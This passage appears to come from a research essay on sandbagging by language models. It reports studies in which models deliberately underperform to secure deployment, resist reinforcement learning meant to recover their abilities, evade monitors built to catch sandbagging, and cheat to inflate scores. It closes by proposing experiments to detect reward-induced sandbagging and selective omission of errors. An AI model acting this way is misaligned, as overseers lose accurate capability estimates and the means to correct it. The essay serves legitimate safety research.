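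It also describes a test in which a model had the goal of advancing mathematics and learned that it wouldn't be deployed if it got more than half of the questions right. Nobody told it to fail, but its score dropped, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. In OpenAI's confession tests, which used a similar threshold, the model also submitted wrong answers. So a model can work out for itself that a lower score serves its goal, at least when the prompt makes the connection obvious.

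Most experiments on detecting sandbagging train models to underperform, so that the researchers know which ones are doing it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five versions of Llama 3.3 70B, two of which underperformed on certain tests. Another team spent 160 person-hours trying to identify the sandbaggers from the models' responses and internal activations. It classified one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three harmless models. After another 80 hours, in which it could also train the models, it classified two correctly.

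The sandbagging was much easier to remove than to detect. Training on a single correct demonstration from the same test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. But it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so a rise in score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues caution that underperformance trained in this way may be easier to remove than underperformance a model develops on its own.

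The correct demonstrations don't have to come from an expert. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports an experiment by Ryd and colleagues, who trained a model to give plausible wrong answers and then tried to recover its ability using weaker models as supervisors. Training the model to imitate a supervisor's answers, and then training it with the supervisor's rewards, recovered 88% to 99% of full performance. Rewards alone nearly always failed, because the model either learned to fool the supervisor or never tried a correct answer for the reward to reinforce. When the model could tell training from deployment, recovery with the weakest supervisor fell from 88% to 36% in maths and from 99% to 60% in science.

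This could make sandbagging hard to reverse if a discrimination reward caused it. A developer might notice the fall in accuracy and add a bonus for right answers, but the bonus would have no effect on questions where the model no longer tried to answer correctly. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) showed in *Exploration Hacking* that models can resist reinforcement learning in this way. Models they had trained to underperform selectively resisted attempts to recover their abilities while performing normally on related tasks. The paper also reports that frontier models can reason explicitly about limiting what they try during training if they have enough information about their situation.

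Other detection methods also have weaknesses. Someone who guesses on 100 questions with four options each should get about 25 right, so a score of 10 would suggest that they recognise the right answers and avoid them. Neuropsychologists use this principle to detect patients who fake an impairment. But when *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried it on small models told to underperform, the models favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. A model that always picks the same position scores close to chance, so the test would miss it. Probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, vary in quality from model to model and carry over poorly to new kinds of deception, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026).

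Hidden reasoning is a useful source of evidence, but it may be getting less reliable. In tests that pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, OpenAI found that the model could sandbag without being caught, even by monitors built to detect sandbagging (*Safety overview*, 2026). This shows that Astra can hide sandbagging, but not whether it does so in ordinary use. Reported misbehaviour in ordinary tests more often inflates scores than lowers them, as one would expect from models rewarded mostly for passing tests. METR estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete tasks of about 11 hours half the time if cheating counted as failure, and tasks of more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

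### How to test whether a discrimination reward causes sandbagging

No known study has found sandbagging caused by a discrimination reward. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because hardly anyone has trained a model on such a reward while letting it choose its own answers. LACIE came closest to this setup, but its training gave the models little chance to learn to sandbag. Prover-verifier games do lower accuracy, but their reward gives the prover no general reason to fail on purpose.

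A direct test would be to train several copies of one model on the same questions. One copy would get a discrimination reward for answers it chose itself, another would get the same reward for explaining fixed answers, and a third would get a reward for correctness alone. Further copies could get the discrimination reward plus bonuses of different sizes for right answers, to check whether sandbagging disappears near the bonus size theory predicts.

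The researchers should first measure each model's answer accuracy on new questions. They would need about 1,100 questions per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 75%, or fewer if they compared the models question by question. A fall alone wouldn't prove sandbagging, since training can also damage a model's abilities. To distinguish the two, the researchers could then train every model briefly on a few correct demonstrations. If the model trained with the discrimination reward recovered much more accuracy than the others, it had probably kept the ability to answer correctly.

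How hard the errors are to spot matters just as much. New raters would judge the wrong answers without seeing an explanation, as in Zhu and colleagues' answer-only condition. If they rejected far more of the trained model's wrong answers than of the original model's, the errors had become more obvious. The most informative questions would be those that the original model usually got right and the trained one got wrong. A negative price for the coat would be much more suspicious than $50. The researchers should also look separately at hard questions, where the incentive to sandbag is strongest.

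Finally, people and models that took no part in training should judge the answers with their explanations. If only the training rater's verdicts improve, the model has probably learned a signal that works on that rater alone. The researchers would also need to have the trained model explain a fixed set of old answers. Otherwise, verdicts could improve because the model's errors became easier to spot, even if its explanations were no better.

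| What the model learned | Answer accuracy | Wrong answers rejected without an explanation | New raters' verdicts on old answers with new explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| To explain better | About the same | About the same | Better |
| To sandbag | Falls, then recovers with demonstrations | More | About the same |
| To signal to one rater | About the same | About the same | About the same |

A model could learn more than one of these at once, so real results would probably be less clear-cut. The fixed answers could also help test for strategic flagging. Researchers could plant two errors of different importance in each answer and ask the model in a separate conversation to find every fault. If it found both there but regularly mentioned only the less important one to the rater, it would be leaving out errors it could detect. Comparing this with its behaviour before training would show whether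 the reward had taught it to do so.
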